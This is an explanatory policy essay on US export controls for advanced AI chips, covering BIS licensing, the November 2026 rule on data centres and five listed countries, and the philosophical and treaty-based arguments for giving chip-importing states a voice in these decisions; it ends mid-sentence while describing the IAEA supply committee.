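# Giving chip-importing states a say in AI chip export and allocation decisions

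## How exports of advanced AI chips are decided today

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Firms in a handful of countries make them, and through its own export rules the United States decides which other countries may buy them and on what terms. Countries that depend on imports can object, bargain or submit comments, but they have no vote. International bodies in other fields, including nuclear energy, give buyers a share in comparable decisions through board seats, weighted votes or rights of review. These bodies are the obvious models for giving chip-importing states a say.

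### The chips and the countries that make them

An AI chip does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the US company Nvidia. Other chips are still often compared with its H100, which went on sale in 2022. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of such chips, and the processing power they supply is called compute.

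No country makes these chips alone. US firms, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of them, using software that also comes mainly from US firms. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. It prints the finest circuits with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and it buys chemicals and several kinds of equipment from Japan. The fast memory beside the processor comes mostly from South Korea. These countries are the supplier states, because their firms carry out steps that others cannot replace. Almost every other country is an importing state, though the distinction is not always clear. Malaysia, for example, imports its AI chips but also has a large chip assembly and testing industry.

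### Licences, the foreign direct product rule and the Entity List

An export licence is a government's permission for one shipment, or one class of shipments, to a foreign buyer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, publishes a control list of goods and technologies that need a licence and handles the applications. Its rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A chip shipped to Singapore therefore stays under US rules if one Singaporean firm resells it to another.

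BIS also announces in advance how it will review license applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses a license unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. Under a "presumption of approval", it grants one unless it finds a problem. Under "case by case" review, it presumes neither outcome. Much of the policy depends on which standard BIS chooses, and BIS can change the standard without changing the control list.

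US export rules can apply to a chip that is made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia without ever entering the United States. They do so through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that companies make abroad with certain US technology, as Holland & Knight's *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures To Strengthen Export Controls On China* (2022) explains. The seller needs a US licence, as it would for goods shipped from the United States, if three conditions are met: the maker used listed US technology or software, or a plant whose major equipment derives from them; the product meets the rule's technical description; and the product is going to a destination or company within the rule's scope. Every leading chip factory uses US tools, so practically all advanced AI chips meet the first condition.

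The US enforces the rule against companies in allied countries. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the German firm Robert Bosch agreed in June 2026 to a penalty of about $36 million for sending about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without a US licence.

Those sales were unlawful because Huawei was on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and bodies that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. BIS generally presumes that it will deny applications for these licences. The restriction also covers goods sent through a third country. Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking machines, shipped equipment to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and from there to a listed Chinese company. In February 2026 it agreed to pay BIS about $252 million, twice the value of the goods.

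### US chip rules from October 2022 to July 2026

Before October 2022, US chip controls rested largely on a list agreed with other exporting countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of four supplier groups. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, uses that list as the baseline in its timeline of the controls. On 7 October 2022, BIS acted unilaterally, requiring licences to export high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. Reuters' *Restricting exports of sensitive technology to China* (2022) also describes two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. The first provisions took effect five days after BIS issued them, and public comments were due by 12 December.

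BIS has continued to issue rules first and collect comments afterward. Most of its chip controls are "interim final rules", which bind from their effective date but can be revised in response to comments.

BIS expanded its licence requirements in October 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists more than forty destinations that needed licences under the update, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam. BIS presumed approval for roughly half of them, including these three. It kept the presumption of denial for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China. It also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in those places, so that a Chinese firm could not buy through a foreign branch. In December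 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further foreign direct product rules for the machines that make chips.

The most ambitious scheme was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted every country into three tiers, with close allies in the top tier and Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in the bottom one. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* defines the middle tier as all other countries. BIS capped the compute that each middle-tier country could import, with a higher cap for governments that made certain commitments to the US government. Brazil, Singapore and the UAE were all in the middle tier, and none of them had taken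 part in defining it.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is hard to say how much the foreign protests influenced the decision, since chip companies were also objecting and a new president had taken office after the rule was issued.

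Later changes came piecemeal. On 13 January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, as President Trump had announced five weeks earlier. To protect American buyers, applicants must show that the sales will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to US customers, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that US customers receive (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product.

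In March 2026 the press reported a draft rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and the Commerce Department withdrew it the same month. Exporters were left unsure which parts of the earlier controls still applied. At the end of May, BIS issued guidance on one of these points. Exports to Chinese-owned buyers still required licences, wherever the buyers were, because that requirement predated the abandoned 2025 rule (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

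### The rule of 19 November 2026

The current rule has two main parts, one on how data centres use their chips and one on where the chips go. Accounts of its date differ because it came out in stages. BIS announced it on 15 November, filed it for public inspection on the 16th and published it in the Federal Register on the 19th, when it took effect. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* also gives the 19th as the publication date. The rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS had stopped applying it.

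The data-centre part covers rented compute. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent time on them in a third country, and BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export because nothing was shipped to the user. Exporters now need a licence, whatever the destination country, if they know that controlled chips are going to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

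TPP stands for total processing performance, the measure that BIS uses to decide which chips are advanced. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can do at its peak, and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. An H100 does about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800 TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so 12 million corresponds to about 760 H100s. That is small for a commercial data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the 2025 rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order. The count covers only the compute that the restricted companies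 receive, at one site or across several that work as a single pool. A much larger centre with few such customers stays below the line.

Several provisions extend the duty to firms that never dealt with an American seller. If a data centre will not or cannot give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. If an operator starts with permitted customers and later takes on Chinese ones above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS can also notify individual companies in writing that they now need a licence to send specified goods to certain persons or destinations, which lets it act quickly against a single suspect buyer. One exemption covers systems that only rank or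 recommend products and content, provided that the exporter reports them.

The other part is a list of countries. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer's intended use. BIS's stated reason is the risk of diversion, in which chips are passed on to users the rules bar. No licence is needed if the recipient has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The data-centre part has no such exemption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also includes the UAE among the countries covered, but with a different exemption, for transactions that involve only entities the US government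 has approved in advance.

The rule also affects other countries. It narrows the ways a chip factory can show that an advanced chip does not need a licence, and the available options depend largely on where the chip's designer has its headquarters. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot obtain "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them by name.

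It is unclear which part of the US government a foreign government should have talked to. The press release from BIS (2026) said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale sees a split between agencies behind the wording. It also doubts that existing law lets BIS regulate compute rental at all, because BIS had backed a bill to widen its power over remote access and Congress has not passed it. A court might agree, but until then exporters have to comply.

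### What importing states could do

The listed countries had four days between the rule's announcement and its entry into force. US law does not require more. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice about a different and still suspended rule, cites the section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the agency make such changes without prior notice and comment. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the licences became compulsory. Foreign ministries may comment on the same footing as chip companies and private citizens. Chip companies also have other ways to reach policymakers. In April 2026, the head of a trade body with 80 technology companies as members presented the industry's view of chip policy to a committee of the US House of Representatives (Oxman, 2026).

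The list can grow by the same route. The Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). That consultation stays inside the US government. When BIS judges applications, officials will weigh how effective the importing country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Malaysia or Thailand can therefore improve its companies' chances by tightening its own controls, but BIS decides whether it has done enough.

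Singapore's first response was cautious. On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, it was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

Bargaining has helped importing states more than comments have, at least in the UAE's case. The UAE had needed licences since 2023. In May 2025 it signed a framework on AI cooperation with the United States, and in July 2026 BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS publicly cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to prevent diversion, and its promise to match its own AI investments with investments in American data centres and related infrastructure. The November rule kept an exception for approved entities. Few importing states have that much to offer, and the UAE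 gained better treatment for itself but no say in how BIS treats anyone else.

### The four supplier groups

Governments also coordinate export controls in supplier groups, whose members agree on common lists and guidelines and then grant or refuse licences each under its own law. There are four:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment, and ordinary industrial goods that could help to make a nuclear weapon.
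- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, drones and their parts, above all those able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could serve to make chemical or biological weapons.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, including electronics.

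## What a say in chip decisions means, and the arguments for and against it

The five countries on the November 2026 list already have a small say, since they get a few days' notice, a stated reason and a chance to comment. People often use "a say" to mean anything from a few days' warning to a veto, but an argument for one may not support the other.

### Six degrees of voice

A state can take part in a decision that another state or a joint body makes in six ways:

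- Notice: the decision-maker tells the state what it intends to do before the decision takes effect.
- Reasons: the decision-maker explains the decision in enough detail for the state to answer.
- Consultation: the decision-maker asks for the state's views while it can still change its plans, but it may disagree with them.
- A vote: the state's choice counts towards the result under a fixed rule, though others can outvote it.
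- A veto: the decision fails if the state objects.
- A right of review: after the decision, the state can have someone other than the original decision-maker examine it and, in stronger versions, overturn it.

The forms of say from notice to veto are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Review comes after a decision and can be combined with any of the others, so it falls outside that order. A small state may gain more from review than from one vote among forty. Timing also matters, because comments that reach BIS after the licences have become compulsory are closer to a request for amendment than to consultation.

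### Five kinds of decision

"Chip decisions" differ in what they settle and in how long they can wait.

| Kind of decision | What it settles | Example from US practice | Time it can usually take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | Which chips and machines need a licence | The performance level above which a chip counts as advanced | Months |
| Country classification | How the rules treat buyers in a whole country | The five-country list of November 2026 | Weeks or months |
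| Single licence | Whether one shipment, or one class of shipments, may go | A Malaysian cloud company's order for servers | Weeks or months |
| Allocation | How many chips each country or buyer may have | The country caps in the abandoned 2025 rule | Months |
| Emergency cut-off | Whether to stop supplies to a particular buyer at once | A written notice from BIS that a company now needs a licence | Hours or days |

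A state may have more say in some kinds of decision than in others. It could vote on the criteria for classifying countries, receive reasons and a review when its companies fail to get licences, and be told of an emergency cut-off only afterwards. Each side also knows more about some decisions than others. Supplier states know most about chips, so they have the most to add to a control list. A country's own government is well placed to find out whether chips are being smuggled through its ports, though it also has an interest in understating the problem.

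### Two test cases

In the country-listing case, officials in a supplier state propose requiring licences for all chip exports to five importing states because of the risk of diversion. The case resembles the November list but begins earlier, while the five governments can still change the result. No decision is needed this week, and a mistake is hard to undo once investors have taken their data centres elsewhere.

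A good procedure would present the evidence on each state separately, since a grey market in one is weak evidence about another. It would give each government time to respond or tighten its own controls, end on a date fixed in advance, and tell listed states how to get off the list. It would also have to stop buyers from stockpiling during the delay. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* reports that after the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict certain chipmaking machines, Chinese firms rushed to stockpile older models, which the Netherlands did not bring under its own licensing until September 2024. A ceiling on shipments during the consultation would remove much of the incentive to stockpile.

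In the diversion case, intelligence arrives that one data-centre operator is passing chips to a barred user this week. A good procedure stops further supplies to that operator within hours or days, without warning it, exposing the source or affecting the country's other buyers. Someone in the host state probably has to know, because only its police or customs officers can enter the building, but that could be one trusted official. Reasons and a review should follow quickly, since a wrongly accused operator may go out of business during a long wait.

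A six-month consultation would be useless against the diversion, and a same-day decision by three officials would give the five listed states nothing.

### The moral argument

The moral case for giving importing states a part in chip decisions rests on three claims:

1. Decisions about chip exports deeply affect the people of importing states.
2. Whoever uses power in ways that deeply affect people, or coerces them, owes them a part in deciding how to use it.
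3. Governments can take that part on behalf of their people.

Malaysia is an example of how much a country can stake on foreign chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's most advanced processors. A rule that BIS had just issued, but never enforced, would have limited the country to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Because the cap counted processing power, it would have allowed only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The same analysis projected that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of the Malaysian total. Part of what Malaysia stood to lose was therefore income from the kind of company the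 controls target, which makes its complaint weaker than the total suggests.

#### Whom a decision affects

Most of the philosophical dispute is about why being affected, or coerced, should entitle anyone to take part. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin 2007) starts from the problem that a group cannot vote on who belongs to it until its membership is settled. Including everyone whose interests the decision affects is circular, because whom it affects depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who votes. Goodin argues that avoiding the circle means including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and accepts that this comes to "virtually everyone everywhere".

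For chips, "everyone" includes China, whose companies the controls are meant to hold back. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. By that measure, China might even have the heaviest vote on the controls aimed at it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle therefore cannot serve its original purpose of determining who belongs to a voting group.

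The objection is strong against giving importing states a vote but weak against other degrees of voice. An accused person has no seat on the jury, despite having the largest stake in the verdict, but still hears the charge, answers it and can appeal. By the same reasoning, a supplier could owe an explanation even to a state it means to exclude. In the country-listing case the five states are, in a sense, the accused, so they have a good claim to help set the criteria and contest the evidence, but a poor claim to vote on their own listing.

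#### Whether refusing to sell is coercion

The philosopher Arash Abizadeh bases the right to a say on coercion, which picks out a narrower group. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), he argues that democratic theory requires a state to justify its coercive power to everyone subject to it, by giving them a part in the political process, and that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens. He concludes that foreigners must share control of the border, or must at least have had a share in the decision to leave it to the citizens. His subject is migration, and anyone who extends the argument to chips has to show that export controls coerce foreigners too.

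One objection is that refusing to sell chips is not coercion. The philosopher David Miller made a similar point about immigration in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), a reply to Abizadeh. He distinguishes coercion, which forces someone into a particular act, from prevention, which closes off one option and leaves others open. Prevention may restrict freedom, he argues, but it does not entitle anyone to a democratic say in the decision. A Malaysian company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can still rent computing power from an American cloud provider or buy worse chips.

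Under Abizadeh's own definition, a threat subjects people to coercion if a state announces that it will make them worse off for doing something, does so to give them a reason not to do it, and they believe that it can and will. A threat of physical force, such as imprisonment, is enough. It does not matter whether they ever wanted to do the forbidden thing. When BIS forbids an American exporter to ship to Malaysia, it threatens the exporter, and the Malaysian buyer merely finds no seller. But the US also threatens the buyer directly. Its rules forbid the buyer to resell the chips to a neighbouring country without a licence, and a foreign firm that disobeys risks a fine, like the one Bosch received, or being put on the Entity List. "Refusing to sell" is also an odd description of a rule that stops Nvidia from selling to customers it would gladly serve.

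So the coercion argument has real force for resale and foreign-made goods, but much less for a first sale from the United States. Even in the first two cases, it faces an objection from *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, which argues that a state owes democratic justification only to people it coerces involuntarily and indefinitely. A company that chose to deal in American chips hardly meets that test, unless no other chips are worth buying. Giving a say to those "coerced" or "subject to the law", instead of those "affected", doesn't settle the theory either. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best account of being subject to a law. They suggest treating the principle that those subject to a law should have a say as part of the wider principle about affected interests.

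Unequal stakes are less of a problem than they seem, because rights of participation can vary with them. Abizadeh would give the weakest rights to foreigners for whom entry is worth little, stronger rights to those who need it for a decent range of options, and perhaps the strongest to citizens. Applied to chips, this would let Americans, whose security the controls protect, keep the largest say, and would give a country with gigawatts under construction a larger say than one with no plans. He also allows that a state might admit foreigners to its domestic procedure, without any new international body. BIS could do the same by giving importing governments a formal standing that chip companies and private citizens do not have.

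#### Whether governments speak for their people

The coercion argument gives people and companies a claim to a say, but the proposals for chip decisions would give seats to governments, some of which do not answer to their people. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane raise this objection to the idea that a global body is legitimate whenever states have consented to it. They argue that an undemocratic state that abuses its citizens has no legitimacy to pass on, and that requiring universal consent would give tyrannies a veto.

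This counts heavily against giving every importing state a veto, but less against hearing their views. An importing government may represent its people badly, but officials in Washington do not represent them at all, and Buchanan and Keohane themselves worry that democracies disregard the interests of foreigners. A procedure could also take evidence from parliaments, companies and civil society groups in the importing state, and that evidence would not depend on the government's good faith.

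#### Whether good results are enough

If the controls keep dangerous military systems out of hostile hands and make Malaysians safer along with everyone else, a supplier might ask why it matters who decided. Abizadeh answers that even an enlightened autocrat's just laws lack democratic standing, but this will not persuade anyone who cares mainly about outcomes.

Buchanan and Keohane offer such readers a better reply. They agree that benefits are the main justification for global institutions. But outsiders cannot judge the benefits if insiders keep the information, just as a buyer has reason to distrust a used car that the seller will not let a mechanic inspect. Observers disagree about whether chip controls work. In *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank that favours tighter controls, credits them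 with helping to raise America's share of the world's AI compute to about 75 per cent, compared with China's 15 per cent. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail, because of smuggling and because Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have learned to do more with less hardware. A Thai minister who sees only the conclusion of a US assessment cannot tell which view is right.

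### A more modest standard

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two senses of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Their own standard is for normative legitimacy, and it requires less than giving everyone a vote.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard for an institution's legitimacy has three parts. First, there is a strong presumption that rights-respecting democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. Second, the institution must avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and live up to its own declared goals and procedures. Third, it must give outsiders enough reliable information to check all this and to challenge the terms on which it is held accountable. This includes publicly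 justifying its more controversial policies in time for critics to respond, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedures of domestic administrative law. They say that legitimacy does not, at least at present, require everyone affected to take part.

They wrote this standard for bodies that states create together, such as the World Trade Organization, so it fits one country's licensing agency only loosely. Still, BIS makes rules for companies abroad and punishes those that break them, so the comparison is fair up to a point. By this standard, the November rule's weaknesses are that democracies such as Brazil have not consented to it and that comments come too late to prevent the first losses. In the country-listing case, the standard would call for published criteria and an early hearing. In the diversion case, it would allow a secret decision if somebody outside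 the agency could check it later.

Buchanan and Keohane also warn against reading too much into consent. A weak state that joins an institution because staying out would be ruinous is not really doing so voluntarily. The same doubt applies to an importing state that tightens its controls to win licences.

Shivam Kumar, a law student in India, derives similar requirements from international law. His essay *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, June 2026) sets out three minimum standards for chip controls: a principled public basis for classifying countries, meaningful participation by affected states in setting the criteria, and some procedure for review. Much of the essay criticizes the three tiers of the 2025 rule, which BIS had stopped applying a year earlier, but the criticism also applies to the five-country list.

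The essay is useful because Kumar doubts his own remedy. He objects to the tiers partly because the United States sorted other countries without their consent. But he acknowledges that published criteria would sort them again, and that the technologically stronger states would have the most influence over what counted as a principled criterion. He still prefers an imperfect shared arrangement to none. His example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which in 1996 replaced CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export committee, and which brought in more states and published its lists. The example is less encouraging than he suggests, because the wider membership includes Russia, which since 2022 has blocked updates to the list that would cover emerging technologies.

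### Whether participation buys compliance

Sharing decisions might also make the controls work better, whatever suppliers owe importing states. The United States can order an exporter not to ship, but once the chips are in a warehouse in Malaysia, it depends on Malaysian customs officers, police and company records to learn where they go next. Enforcement costs the host government money and sometimes drives away customers. A government may be more willing to accept those losses for a rule it helped to write. Buchanan and Keohane argue more generally that support based on moral reasons tends to outlast support based on self-interest or fear, because interests shift and threats lose their credibility.

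There is little direct evidence that giving importing states a seat or a vote would produce cooperation. Chatham House does give a reason to want cooperation, arguing that smugglers exploit the gaps between national regimes. It also repeats allegations that traders use Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets for China.

The closest real test of giving other states a say involved two suppliers, the Netherlands and Japan. Both negotiated with Washington and then restricted sales of chipmaking machines, at some cost. ASML still drew 27 per cent of its 2025 revenue from China, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 commentary. The Dutch and Japanese controls came 9 to 11 months after the first US ones, by the Foundation for American Innovation's count, and both countries chose licensing systems milder than the US presumption of denial. The later, weaker rules could be seen as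 a failure of negotiation, or as a concession needed to get any Dutch and Japanese controls at all.

A supplier can also reward enforcement without giving importing states a say, as BIS does when it weighs a country's own controls in its licensing decisions. A say has to add something to that reward, and it is most likely to do so where outsiders cannot see the enforcement effort. For example, BIS can check whether Malaysia has passed a law, but it can hardly tell how carefully an inspector examined a crate of servers.

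Survey experiments can test one step in this argument. Researchers describe an international body to randomly assigned groups of people, vary one detail of its procedure, such as who gets a vote, and compare how much confidence each group expresses. Because the groups are assigned at random, a difference between them shows that the procedure changed opinion. This is evidence about legitimacy in the sociological sense, which matters because governments lose political support when they back bodies that their voters distrust.

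The survey does not show that governments would enforce better. The respondents are ordinary citizens, who mostly have no view of chip licensing and risk nothing by expressing confidence. The officials who decide whether to inspect a data centre work within budgets, answer to superiors and sometimes have friends in the industry. A proper test of the practical argument would compare inspections, seizures and prosecutions before and after a state gained a say in the rules, and would compare those changes with the changes in similar states that gained none.

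### The case for keeping the decision in Washington

The experience with chipmaking machines is the best argument for the US deciding alone. While the Netherlands was bringing its rules into line with US ones, Chinese firms bought machines that have since helped them make better chips than they otherwise could. Supporters of the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, conclude that talks with allies need a deadline. The bill would give Washington 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to get allies to match US rules, and would then apply those rules to the companies of allies that had not.

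Importing states also have a conflict of interest. In the country-listing case, they would be judging evidence about their own ports and companies. In the diversion case, each extra government told of the intelligence adds people who might warn the operator. A joint committee would also be harder to hold accountable, because its members could blame one another, whereas Congress can summon BIS officials and rewrite the law if BIS gets a decision wrong. Finally, the power to refuse exports unilaterally gives the United States leverage in negotiations. The UAE promised safeguards and investment to a government that could say no without consulting anyone.

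These arguments are stronger in some cases than in others. Dutch delay did so much damage because ASML could sell what American companies could not. Malaysia has no rival to Nvidia, so consulting it first risks stockpiling, but not the loss of sales to a Malaysian supplier. In the diversion case, the need for speed and secrecy is a decisive argument against a vote or veto, but only a weak one against giving reasons or allowing a review afterwards. American rules have not been steady even though the United States decides alone, and Chatham House thinks that reversals such as the scrapping of the 2025 framework have made it hard for America's partners to plan.

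Suppliers rarely give up control without pressure, and rival chips are the most obvious source of it. That pressure is slight for now but could grow. The Foundation for American Innovation puts Huawei's reported 2026 output of one leading AI chip at 750,000, less than 1 per cent of the production of US-designed chips after adjusting for quality. But CSIS's 2026 commentary argues that each restriction speeds up China's efforts to replace foreign technology and leaves Washington with less leverage. An earlier CSIS analysis said that countries under chip caps might together build a "Third Way" of middling but adequate AI systems that depended less on the United States.

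Importing states can also bargain with sites for data centres. American cloud companies want to build where power is cheap and permits come quickly, and the November rule lets them bring chips into the listed countries without a licence. Those governments could make land and grid connections for American data centres conditional on being consulted about the list, though companies might build elsewhere instead. BIS would also need staff to carry out the consultations. CSIS reports that the agency has cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

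## Treaty promises of access to technology

Three arms-control treaties, on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, contain clauses on access to technology. Importing states have cited these clauses for decades against exporters that refuse to sell, and the results are a fair guide to what a similar promise about compute might achieve.

### The three clauses

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every party except the five recognised nuclear powers renounces nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban those weapons for all parties. In return, all three treaties promise the parties continued access to the same technology for peaceful purposes.

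Article IV of the NPT preserves the parties' "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy peacefully, as long as they keep their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. The parties also "undertake to facilitate, and have the right to participate in, the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention repeats the promise of exchange, almost word for word, for biological agents and toxins. It also requires parties to carry out the convention in a way "designed to avoid hampering" one another's economic or technological development.

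Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes furthest. It promises exchange and also forbids parties to maintain restrictions on chemical trade with one another that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention, including restrictions "in any international agreements". Parties must also review their own trade rules to make them consistent with the convention's purpose.

### A right to receive, or a right not to be hindered

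On the strong reading, these clauses entitle a party that meets its own obligations to receive the technology. "Undertake to facilitate" is a promise to act, and a supplier that refuses a party in good standing breaks it. Developing countries add that they gave up the weapons in exchange for this promise.

On the weak reading, a party has only a right not to be hindered except for reasons the treaty recognises. A party can "participate in" an exchange only with a willing partner, and the clauses set no quantity, price or delivery date. They are also subject to the treaties' other duties, especially the duty not to help anyone make the banned weapons. A government can also hardly promise to deliver goods that private companies own.

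The wording fits the weak reading better, but "undertake to facilitate" must create some obligation. On either reading, a supplier would find it hard to justify refusing all nuclear trade with an inspected, law-abiding party without giving a weapons-related reason. Most actual disputes are about which reasons count as weapons-related and who decides.

### The quarrel with the supplier groups

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons made partly from materials bought from Western companies. The members of each group agreed on its guidelines without including the importing states that the guidelines would affect.

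The loudest critics have come from the Non-Aligned Movement, an association of about 120 mostly developing countries that began as an alternative to the two Cold War blocs. They argue that the treaties already set the conditions for trade, and that a closed club of exporters has no authority to add more. Their best example is the extra criteria that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 2011 for exporting technology to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel. These criteria apply even to buyers whose nuclear sites are all open to inspectors.

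The suppliers reply that their controls carry out the treaties. The NPT forbids exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states unless the material comes under inspection. The biological and chemical conventions forbid parties from helping anyone acquire the weapons. An exporter that sells without checking its buyer therefore risks breaking a treaty. This reply justifies checking buyers, but it does less to justify deliberating in secret or refusing buyers who meet every condition the treaty sets.

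In 1992, as negotiators were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, Australia announced on behalf of the Australia Group that its members would review their export controls, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the convention. The group still exists, and its members still decide for themselves which buyers they trust.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. At its 1987 General Conference, one delegate complained that the more developing countries fulfilled their treaty obligations, the less they benefited from nuclear energy. According to the IAEA record, the delegate also said that a committee on nuclear supply had failed after more than five years of work.

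### The Committee on Assurances of Supply

That committee was the most serious attempt to get suppliers and importers to agree on terms of trade. Importers had learned during the 1970s how quickly suppliers could change those terms. In 1977 Canada stopped uranium shipments to Western Europe and Japan while it demanded stricter conditions, and a 1978 US law required Washington to renegotiate its existing nuclear agreements. Importers, including rich countries, were therefore complaining partly about suppliers rewriting contracts after signing them.

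In June 1980 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply to advise on how to make supplies of nuclear material, equipment, technology and fuel services more predictable over the long term, and to define the IAEA's role in this. Supply had to be consistent with "mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation", but the two sides never agreed on what those were.

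Importers, led by developing countries, wanted long-term guarantees and protection against suppliers that changed the conditions unilaterally. Several important importers, including India, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil, were then outside the NPT and refused to open all their nuclear sites to inspection as a condition of trade. Suppliers were willing to make supply more reliable if they could keep strict conditions on use. France, for example, favoured a market that guaranteed users a supply at a reasonable price and ensured that transfers were used peacefully, according to the IAEA record of its 1980 conference. Hopes were high at first. In the UN General Assembly that year, Austria welcomed the committee as a follow-up to a recently completed international study of the nuclear fuel cycle.

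The United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982), a progress report that the IAEA supplied for a planned UN conference on nuclear energy, describes the committee's first two years. About 50 states attended its five sessions. They agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus, and they compiled an agenda of eight headings, to which members could add topics without anyone else endorsing them. Two working groups, open to all, met between sessions:

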